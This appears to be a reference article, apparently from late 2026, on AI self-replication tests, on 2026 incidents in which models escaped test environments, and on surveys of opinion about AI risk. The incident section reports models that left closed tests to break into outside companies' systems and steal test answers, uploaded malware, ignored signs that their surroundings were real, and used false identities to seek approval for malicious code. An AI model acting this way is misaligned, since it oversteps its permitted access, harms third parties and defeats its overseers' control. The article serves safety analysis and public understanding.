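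Whether the models had passed the red line depends on how it is defined. In the main trials, people had told the models to copy themselves, so the models crossed a line defined by the ability to self-replicate, but not one defined by doing so without human approval. Both papers cite the Asilomar Principles of 2017 as a warning that self-replication and self-improvement are enough for AI to outsmart humanity. The principles do not contain this warning, only a call for strict controls on such systems.

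### Harder tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to measure how well models handle the parts of self-replication that the Fudan team had made easy. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, check whether a model can obtain money and computing power, copy model weights out of a company, install the copy elsewhere, and keep it running. The best of five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. It had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

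BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that AI models' success rates on the AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to more than 60 per cent by mid-2025. The institute's own *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls these tests "simplified", and the institute still thought replication outside the laboratory unlikely.

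Success rates on separate tasks overstate how often a system can complete the whole sequence, because one failure can end the attempt. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) describes an experiment with AI-driven malware. The agent found a weakness about 80 per cent of the time, exploited it 53 per cent of the time and then copied itself 88 per cent of the time, using ready-made tools to help with the last stage. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37 per cent.

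In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, published a test in which models had to break into a vulnerable computer on a closed network and start a working copy of themselves there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, while two Qwen models ranged from 6 to 33 per cent. An Anthropic model from a year earlier had succeeded in about 5 per cent, according to The Decoder. In *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, Min (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that autonomous self-replication was "no longer hypothetical".

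Claude's figure of 81 per cent is for installing a copy of a Qwen model rather than of itself, because it had no access to its own weights. Any further copying would depend on Qwen's abilities, and no Qwen model in the same study succeeded in more than a third of its attempts. The models were also told to replicate, so the test did not measure whether they would choose to.

Security experts objected mainly that the researchers had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts worried more about criminals automating known methods than about a model acting alone. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living, compared many such environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. Futurism's *Be Fruitful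 and Multiply* reports both his view and that of Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, who thought people were rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

O'Reilly's objection is strong for a well-run company, but spreading doesn't require a high success rate. A program spreads if each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before somebody removes it. An agent that succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts will make two copies on average if it has time for 20 attempts. Good monitoring therefore helps mainly by reducing the number of attempts, but many devices have no monitoring.

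The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic studied poorly protected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, in research it announced on 12 October 2026. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps needed to replicate but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests that the researchers had simplified by removing some security barriers. Anthropic expected small models to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year if they kept improving at the same rate.

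Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that a model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of nine types of hardware, and that the number of copies might take days to double. If it doubled every five days, one copy would become about a thousand in 50 days. That is much slower than the Morris worm spread, and would give defenders time to react if they noticed. But Anthropic said such a system could adapt to unfamiliar devices and would have no central off switch. The company also stressed that it had not shown a rogue system spreading across real homes.

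### The incidents of 2026

The first real cases became public in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous attacker had entered its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models were responsible. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI had given the models a security test in a closed environment, and that they left it and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. They were loose on the Internet for several days before OpenAI noticed, and they also entered other companies' systems.

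OpenAI said the AI had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution", according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called such conduct "genie behavior", in which a system grants a wish in a way nobody expected. Dietterich and Horvitz had described the same problem in 2015, using the example of an enchanted broom. OpenAI's monitoring systems were also inactive at the time, and they could have flagged the problem more than a day before the break-in, according to a security executive quoted in The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*.

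OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems, as InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports. Two of the companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. One model had also uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and the program reached 15 systems before it was removed. Anthropic said that its models had not set out to escape. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the Internet, although Anthropic had told the models that it wasn't. The company disclosed a fourth case in September.

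Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems after a similar testing error. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a security test, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn*.

In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a database of the country's health system in June, apparently to get information it needed for a task. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell the Australian authorities until 10 September.

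The known damage was modest, though the attacks exposed data belonging to at least one customer of another company. The list of incidents may be incomplete, since the companies found several only when they went looking. Axios reported in September that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. Those cases include much more than break-ins, so the total is a poor guide to how often models enter outside systems.

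### Escape is not self-copying

None of the companies reported that a model had copied its own weights to an outside computer, although people described all of these incidents as AI "escaping". The models that attacked Hugging Face did so over the Internet while still running on computers under OpenAI's control. dpa-AFX described a swarm of more than 1,200 agents, but running many agents at once is an ordinary way to use a model. The program that Claude uploaded did spread to other machines, but it was malware rather than a copy of Claude.

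If an escaped model is still running on a company's own servers, the company can stop it by switching them off, provided that it notices. But if the model has installed itself on thousands of strangers' computers, their owners would have to find and remove every copy.

In 2026, the most capable models could escape but could not easily copy themselves elsewhere, because they needed large amounts of specialised hardware that few break-ins would provide. Models small enough to run on a household device could copy themselves almost anywhere, but they were much worse at breaking into other computers. That October, Anthropic forecast that small models would soon overcome this weakness.

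### The containment letter

On 13 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its study, the scientists published their open letter. The number of signers grew quickly. Boursorama's *IA* reported about 225 from 21 countries, dpa-AFX counted 463 from 34 countries, and the total had reached 499 by 19 October. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Toby Walsh, who had organised the KAIST boycott, and the two leaders of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. Most earlier letters had concerned machines that did not yet exist. These signers could point to specific events from the past few months, and they made three specific requests:

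1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should contain them much more securely, and should "initially default to air gapping" them.
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to agree on standards for safe behaviour and containment, including safe ways to give models Internet access, and to keep track of failures.
3. Organisations must report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

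Air-gapping would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because a model can't enter a company's network if no connection leads there. But in 1993 Vernor Vinge doubted that containment would hold, because he thought a clever machine would talk its keepers into letting it out. There is now a little evidence on this point. According to CBS News, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had created false identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. The attempts failed, but an air gap would not stop a model that could persuade someone to carry something across it.

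A more immediate problem is that the request covers so many models. InfoCom explains that the signers meant models able to find and exploit weaknesses in software. By late 2026 that described every leading model, and most customers use these models over the Internet. A company loses little by air-gapping a model during a test, but an air-gapped product would be nearly useless to most customers. The signers recognised this, so they called air-gapping a first default and asked the new body to standardise methods that permit more access.

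The request would also do little about the small models in Anthropic's study. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on a connected computer, and a criminal who wants software to spread will ignore a request to contain it. The letter was therefore aimed mainly at escapes from laboratories willing to cooperate.

Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports that Walsh thought the proposed body would be valuable mainly for sharing information. He compared it to the investigation of air accidents, which lets a whole industry learn from one airline's crash, and added that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations. The comparison is a good one, except that everybody knows when an aircraft has crashed, while an AI company may be the only one that knows what its model did, or may not know itself.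 A duty to report would have been useful in Australia's case, where OpenAI told the authorities weeks after it discovered the breach, but it would not have helped during the two months before the discovery.

Some press coverage made the letter sound more drastic than it was. The headline of Landymore (2026), *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, continued that models "need to be airgapped for the safety of us all". The signers had asked for airgapping only for models with hacking ability, and only as a starting point. They did not ask anyone to stop or slow development, whereas the Center for AI Safety had argued that escapes might multiply unless companies deliberately slowed down. Nor did they ask for tools for slowing down later, which the employees behind "Pacing the Frontier" wanted.

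The companies made their own proposal in August, when more than 100 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a letter on defending against AI-enabled attacks. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the signatories called on governments to fund cyber defence and on companies of all kinds to strengthen their security. Unlike the scientists' first request, better defences would help against both criminals and escaped models. But potential victims and taxpayers would pay much of the cost of protection against the companies' own products.

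Officials and executives disagreed about whether a new body was necessary. Demis Hassabis called the incidents "early warning shots" and thought some sort of international standards body would eventually be needed, with a certification process that could change quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026). At the same conference, Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted new laws. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, believed the EU's AI Act was already sufficient. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports that the Trump administration opposed binding rules that might hold back innovation and preferred the voluntary accord companies had signed in September.

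### Were these only engineering failures?

Yann LeCun did not sign. Habertürk's *Bilim insanlarından yapay zekâ için uluslararası denetim çağrısı*, drawing on Reuters, reports that he had argued that the recent incidents came from engineering errors rather than an existential threat from AI.

The signers agreed with him about the engineering. According to Boursorama, they wrote that the incidents could be seen as an irresponsible lapse in standard security practice, and that more robust procedures would have prevented them. Walsh said basic measures, such as disconnecting the test environment and giving models fewer permissions, would have stopped some of the break-ins. But the signers also blamed the models' unpredictable behavior, and wanted more research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend.

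Anthropic's cases fit LeCun's explanation best, since someone had left a connection open by mistake. But whether that mistake caused harm could depend on what the model did next. One model stopped when it detected that it was on the real Internet. Others carried on, and in its September assessment Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

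In OpenAI's case, the closed environment was too weak and the monitoring was off, but a model that had only tried to solve the test would have stayed inside. Each incident happened because containment had a gap and a model went through it, so fixing either would have prevented the harm. Containment is the better place to start, because engineers know how to disconnect a computer and nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour. Containment becomes less useful as companies give models more access so they can do more work, and preventing harm then depends more on how the models behave.

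LeCun had a stronger case on whether AI threatens human existence. The models were searching for test answers and similar information, the damage was limited, and the companies could still switch them off. The incidents support one step in Bostrom's argument, that a machine with a harmless goal may do harmful things to achieve it, but they don't show that such a machine could overpower people.

However, LeCun's diagnosis creates another problem for his own position. In 2023 he expected engineers to make advanced AI safe gradually, as they had with jet engines. If the 2026 incidents were engineering failures, engineers at several of the world's leading AI companies had failed to take precautions they already understood. LeCun could reply that engineers made jet engines safe partly by studying failures small enough to survive. The signers gave the same reason for making every containment failure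 public.

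## What surveys of researchers and the public show

People who write or promote open letters often make claims about what researchers think. The signers of the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building them. In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in The New York Times that, in a survey of over 700 researchers, half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Campaigners also make claims about the public. Surveys can check many of these claims, though the results depend a good deal on who replied and how the questions were worded.

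### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Surveys of researchers about loss of control go back more than fifty years. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists by Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain. About half of those who answered his question on machines taking over human affairs considered the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

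Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013, for use in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied (31 per cent). On average, these gave a 31 per cent chance to the two bad outcomes combined, but the four groups differed:

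| Group | Invited | Replied | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 35% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 21% |

The two gloomier groups had attended meetings that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and they replied much more often. People from the general intelligence conferences made up 20 per cent of those invited but 42 per cent of those who replied. If all four groups had replied at the same rate, and those who didn't reply thought like those in their group who did, the overall average would be (88 × 35 + 111 × 36 + 250 × 19 + 100 × 21) ÷ 549, or about 25 per cent instead of 31.

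The members who did not reply may well have thought differently, because people who consider a subject nonsense are less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level machines later than respondents did, but three answers are far too few to settle the matter.

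Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues have surveyed a larger and better-defined group, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The most recent survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), received 2,778 replies, 15 per cent of the researchers it reached. Grace and her colleagues offered each person $50 and kept the invitation vague so that it would not appeal mainly to people with strong views about risk. They checked whether non-response had distorted the results and found no evidence of a large effect.

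The claim in The New York Times came from the 2022 survey. Grace's team had given different respondents slightly different questions about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and repeated them a year later:

| Cause named in the question | Median answer, 2022 | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 5% (149 people) | 5% (1,321 people) |
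| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% (162 people) | 10% (661 people) |

Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Respondents nevertheless gave it a higher figure, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category. Harari and his co-authors used a figure that fits the second question, which 162 people had answered, not 700. Their summary was still fairly close. On a broader question, 48 per cent of respondents in 2022 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. That share fell to 38 per cent in 2023.

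In 2023, 68 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. This supports a modest reading of the 2023 statement on extinction, since many researchers who never signed it also take the possibility seriously.

The survey by Grace and colleagues does not show that the danger is real. They note that AI researchers are not known to be good at forecasting and that small changes in wording affect their answers. In an experiment they cite, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold, depending on how the question was worded and whether it came with examples of other unlikely events. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), produced a lower figure, a median of 2 per cent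 for an extremely bad outcome.

Who is surveyed affects the results even more than how the questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average, compared with 16.2 per cent for researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on this subject. People who sign open letters are self-selected in much the same way.

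*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Only about a fifth of the 111 experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the central idea in Bostrom's argument. Sceptics may be less worried because they haven't read the arguments, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

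### When researchers expected human-level AI

The same surveys produced the forecasts that newspapers quote most. The first of Grace's surveys went to 1,634 researchers, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues conducted the 2019 survey, which they reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and published its forecasts separately.

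| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524, of whom 296 gave forecasts | 17% | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The first two surveys asked different questions, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 doesn't mean that researchers lost confidence. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person. Grace's team set a much harder test by asking about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fall from 2060 to 2047 is more informative because the question stayed the same. It happened over fourteen months in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

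The 2047 figure combines two quite different results. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a curve and averaged the curves. The first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers gave the two equal weight.

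Another group, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, gave an even chance of this by 2116. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. The respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. Someone can therefore quote 17 or 93 years from the same survey, depending on whether they want to sound urgent or calm.

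As of December 2026, machines still cannot do every task, so it is too early to judge the main forecasts. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave the survey's easier milestone a 10 per cent chance of being reached by 2022. It was not reached, which was the likely outcome under that forecast.

Forecasts for particular tasks have done worse. In 2023 the researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. They expected it to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

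Earlier researchers had been more doubtful. At a conference in 2006 to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of those who voted thought machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought it would take more than 50 years. These errors show that researchers can badly underestimate progress in their own field, but not whether they overestimate or underestimate the danger, which is a separate question from timing.

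Researchers' views on the intelligence explosion barely changed across Grace's three surveys. In each, the median respondent thought the argument for it was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. In the surveys' version of the argument, AI systems take over nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The respondents were assuming that human-level AI already existed, so their answers can't be compared directly with those of the more sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, which doubted that anything like an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future. When Grace's team asked how likely a similar explosion in progress was within two years of human-level AI, the median answer was 20 per cent.

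### What researchers want done

Seven months after the pause letter, Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. No option had a majority, so the pause letter's signers did not speak for most researchers. This was true even though Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which made slower progress easier to support because no rival could race ahead.

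Researchers agree much more on the need to study the risks. In 2016, 47 per cent thought society should give AI safety research more priority, and by 2023, 70 per cent did. The question's examples of safety research included both making algorithms easier to understand and studying threats to human existence, so someone worried only about unreliable software could also have agreed.

Grace's team also summarised for respondents Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. Fifty-four per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many seem to agree with Russell about the problem while sharing some of Andrew Ng's doubts about starting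 on it early.

AAAI surveyed opinion again for a new presidential panel on the future of AI research, led by Francesca Rossi, which reported in March 2025. The survey drew 475 replies, about two-thirds of them from academics. About 70 per cent opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas, until people could make it fully safe and controllable. But 77 per cent thought that designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits should come before pursuing general intelligence.

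These results are awkward for the signers of the Statement on Superintelligence, who called for a prohibition seven months later. But the results don't directly test support for that prohibition, because someone could oppose halting work on human-level AI and still support a ban on superintelligence, which goes beyond human-level ability.

About three-quarters of the AAAI respondents also thought that scaling up existing methods, as companies were doing, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. AI's later results in mathematics count against this view, but its defenders can point to the many things machines still do badly and to changes in training methods beyond making models larger. In Etzioni's 2016 poll, most AAAI fellows expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, but people can also disagree about what would count as superintelligence.

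### Would researchers build autonomous weapons?

Zhang and colleagues tested something close to the claim in the 2015 letter. They asked researchers whether they supported or opposed colleagues in their own country developing lethal autonomous weapons for its military, defined as systems that can target and fire on their own once a person has activated them. Of those who answered, 58 per cent strongly opposed this. Far fewer strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (20 per cent) or on military logistics (6 per cent).

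The signers of the 2015 letter were therefore right about opinion in their field, and right to single out one kind of weapon instead of condemning all military work. Opposition also appears stronger than in Moshkina and Arkin's 2007 survey, in which 56 per cent strongly or mildly opposed letting an autonomous robot kill, though many respondents were not researchers.

Zhang's team then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons. Three-quarters said they would avoid the project, and 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. That second group makes up 31 per cent of all respondents, which is a large share if they meant it.

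The closest real case suggests that most would not resign, since only about a dozen of the roughly 4,000 Google employees who signed the letter against Project Maven did. Google gave in before most of them had to decide, but it is easy to say that one would resign, and the survey option also included people who would only threaten to.

Those who replied were also somewhat freer to object than those who didn't, because more of them worked in universities, and a professor whose university builds no weapons can promise to resign over them without much risk. Zhang and colleagues looked up public information about a sample of people who had ignored the survey and found that 80 per cent of respondents worked in universities, compared with 68 per cent of non-respondents. Respondents were also more often doctoral students and had less-cited work. The team thought these differences were too small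 to distort the results seriously.

Researchers working in the United States trusted the US military much less than the American public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, the researchers' average trust in it to develop and use AI in the public interest was 0.73, compared with 1.56 for the public. This helps explain why the protest over Maven baffled so many Pentagon officials. In the same survey, 59 per cent of researchers supported Google's decision to leave the project and 9 per cent opposed it.

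### What the public thinks about autonomous weapons

In May 2013, a month after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, the political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned a poll of 1,000 Americans. According to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), a press release from her university, 55 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and nearly 20 per cent were unsure. Strong opponents made up 39 per cent of all respondents. Critics had accused campaigners of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots". Carpenter therefore used it in some versions of the questions and "fully autonomous weapons" in others, and found no significant difference in the responses.

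The press release highlighted that 73 per cent of active-duty troops were opposed. A sample of 1,000 adults can include very few of them, so this figure is much less reliable than the overall one.

Carpenter thought the poll had legal significance. A clause in the laws of war refers to "the public conscience" as a guide where no specific rule exists, and campaigners argue that public opposition therefore counts against autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, replied in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that pollsters had asked about the weapons without any context. He varied the context in two experiments. Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

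Horowitz's results suggest that many people dislike autonomous weapons but would accept them for a good enough reason. This is a problem for the argument from public conscience, because armies nearly always present new weapons as a way to protect soldiers. The earlier opposition could still be sincere, since people can object to something in general but accept it in a hard case. A treaty is one way for them to commit themselves in advance.

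The most recent large survey found a similar mixture. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, questioned 9,000 internet users in nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The least popular use in every country was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, that machines should never be allowed to decide about life and death without human control. The averages were:

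| | AI finds supply routes in satellite images | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide about life and death |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
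| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The middle of the scale is 4, so only the British opposed the automatic system on average. Yet in all nine countries people agreed, usually by a wide margin, with a principle that seems to forbid it. This is probably partly because the example was a defensive system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield, which is closer to the naval guns that the 2015 signers were willing to allow than to a drone hunting individuals through a city. Jungherr and colleagues expected more opposition to an offensive weapon. It is also easier to agree with a moral principle than to apply it when an enemy is attacking.

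The averages in the table may make the public look slightly more permissive than it is, because they leave out people who said they were unable to assess any of the six military uses. This group ranged from 6.6 per cent of respondents in China to 28.5 per cent in France, and people who objected to autonomous killing on principle were more likely to be in it.

The best predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society in general. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more in favour of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. One explanation they offer is that people who consider AI dangerous don't want their own country to be without it. If so, campaigners who stress how powerful autonomous weapons will be may persuade some listeners that their army needs them, as Horowitz's experiment also suggests.

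### What the public thinks about slowing AI

Americans have been much more likely than researchers to want AI slowed down. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. In Grace's survey three months later, 35 per cent of respondents wanted to slow it and 38 per cent wanted to speed it up.

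Gallup framed the choice differently in a spring 2025 survey of more than 3,000 American adults. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and only 9 per cent preferred speed. This is good evidence that most Americans would accept a slowdown in exchange for safety rules. However, people can accept a slowdown without wanting one, so the 80 per cent should not all count as supporters of a pause. The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll on superintelligence, in which most people approved of a safety condition without being told the drawbacks of meeting or enforcing it.

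Polls like these also can't show how much people care. A voter may want AI to slow down and still choose a candidate because of taxes or health care.

### Fear of losing control in the newspapers

Researchers have complained since at least 2009 that journalists exaggerate the fear of losing control. More than half of Grace's 2023 respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast, a researcher at Stanford University, and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the 2009 panel, measured how often the fear appeared in one newspaper.

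"Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence" analyzed over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, drawn from the more than three million articles The New York Times had published since January 1986. Three paid workers read each paragraph and recorded whether it was optimistic or pessimistic about AI and whether it expressed particular hopes and fears, including the fear that people would lose control of powerful systems. The share of AI articles expressing this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and 2016.

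Optimistic articles were still two to three times as common as pessimistic ones throughout the thirty years. The workers found only 231 mentions of the fear of losing control in that period, so a few articles could noticeably change the figure for a single year. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one of the three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the mentions were mistaken. Such mistakes would inflate the total but would not create a rise over time unless they became more common.

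Fast and Horvitz quote Markoff's report on the 2009 panel as one example of the fear of losing control of AI. Horvitz had chaired the panel, which mostly wanted to reassure people about that risk, and seven years later he counted the coverage of it as evidence of growing concern. Articles about AI began to multiply in late 2009, soon after Markoff's appeared on the front page, but deep learning was also taking off by then and is a likelier cause.

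Later studies disagree about the tone of press coverage of AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites one study that found news coverage often stresses the benefits of AI and plays down the risks. It also cites a 2024 study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who found that newspapers often present AI as something to fear, an opaque and independent force beyond human control. Both findings could be true, since tone may vary between newspapers or within the same one.

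### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and others argued in 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

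The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Whatever they had read, they remained much more concerned about the immediate harms. Researchers also worry about both. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality.

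The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing one risk more means fearing another less. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage, since participants saw only a few headlines. They also do not show whether laws about superintelligence would take up time that politicians need for laws against present harms.
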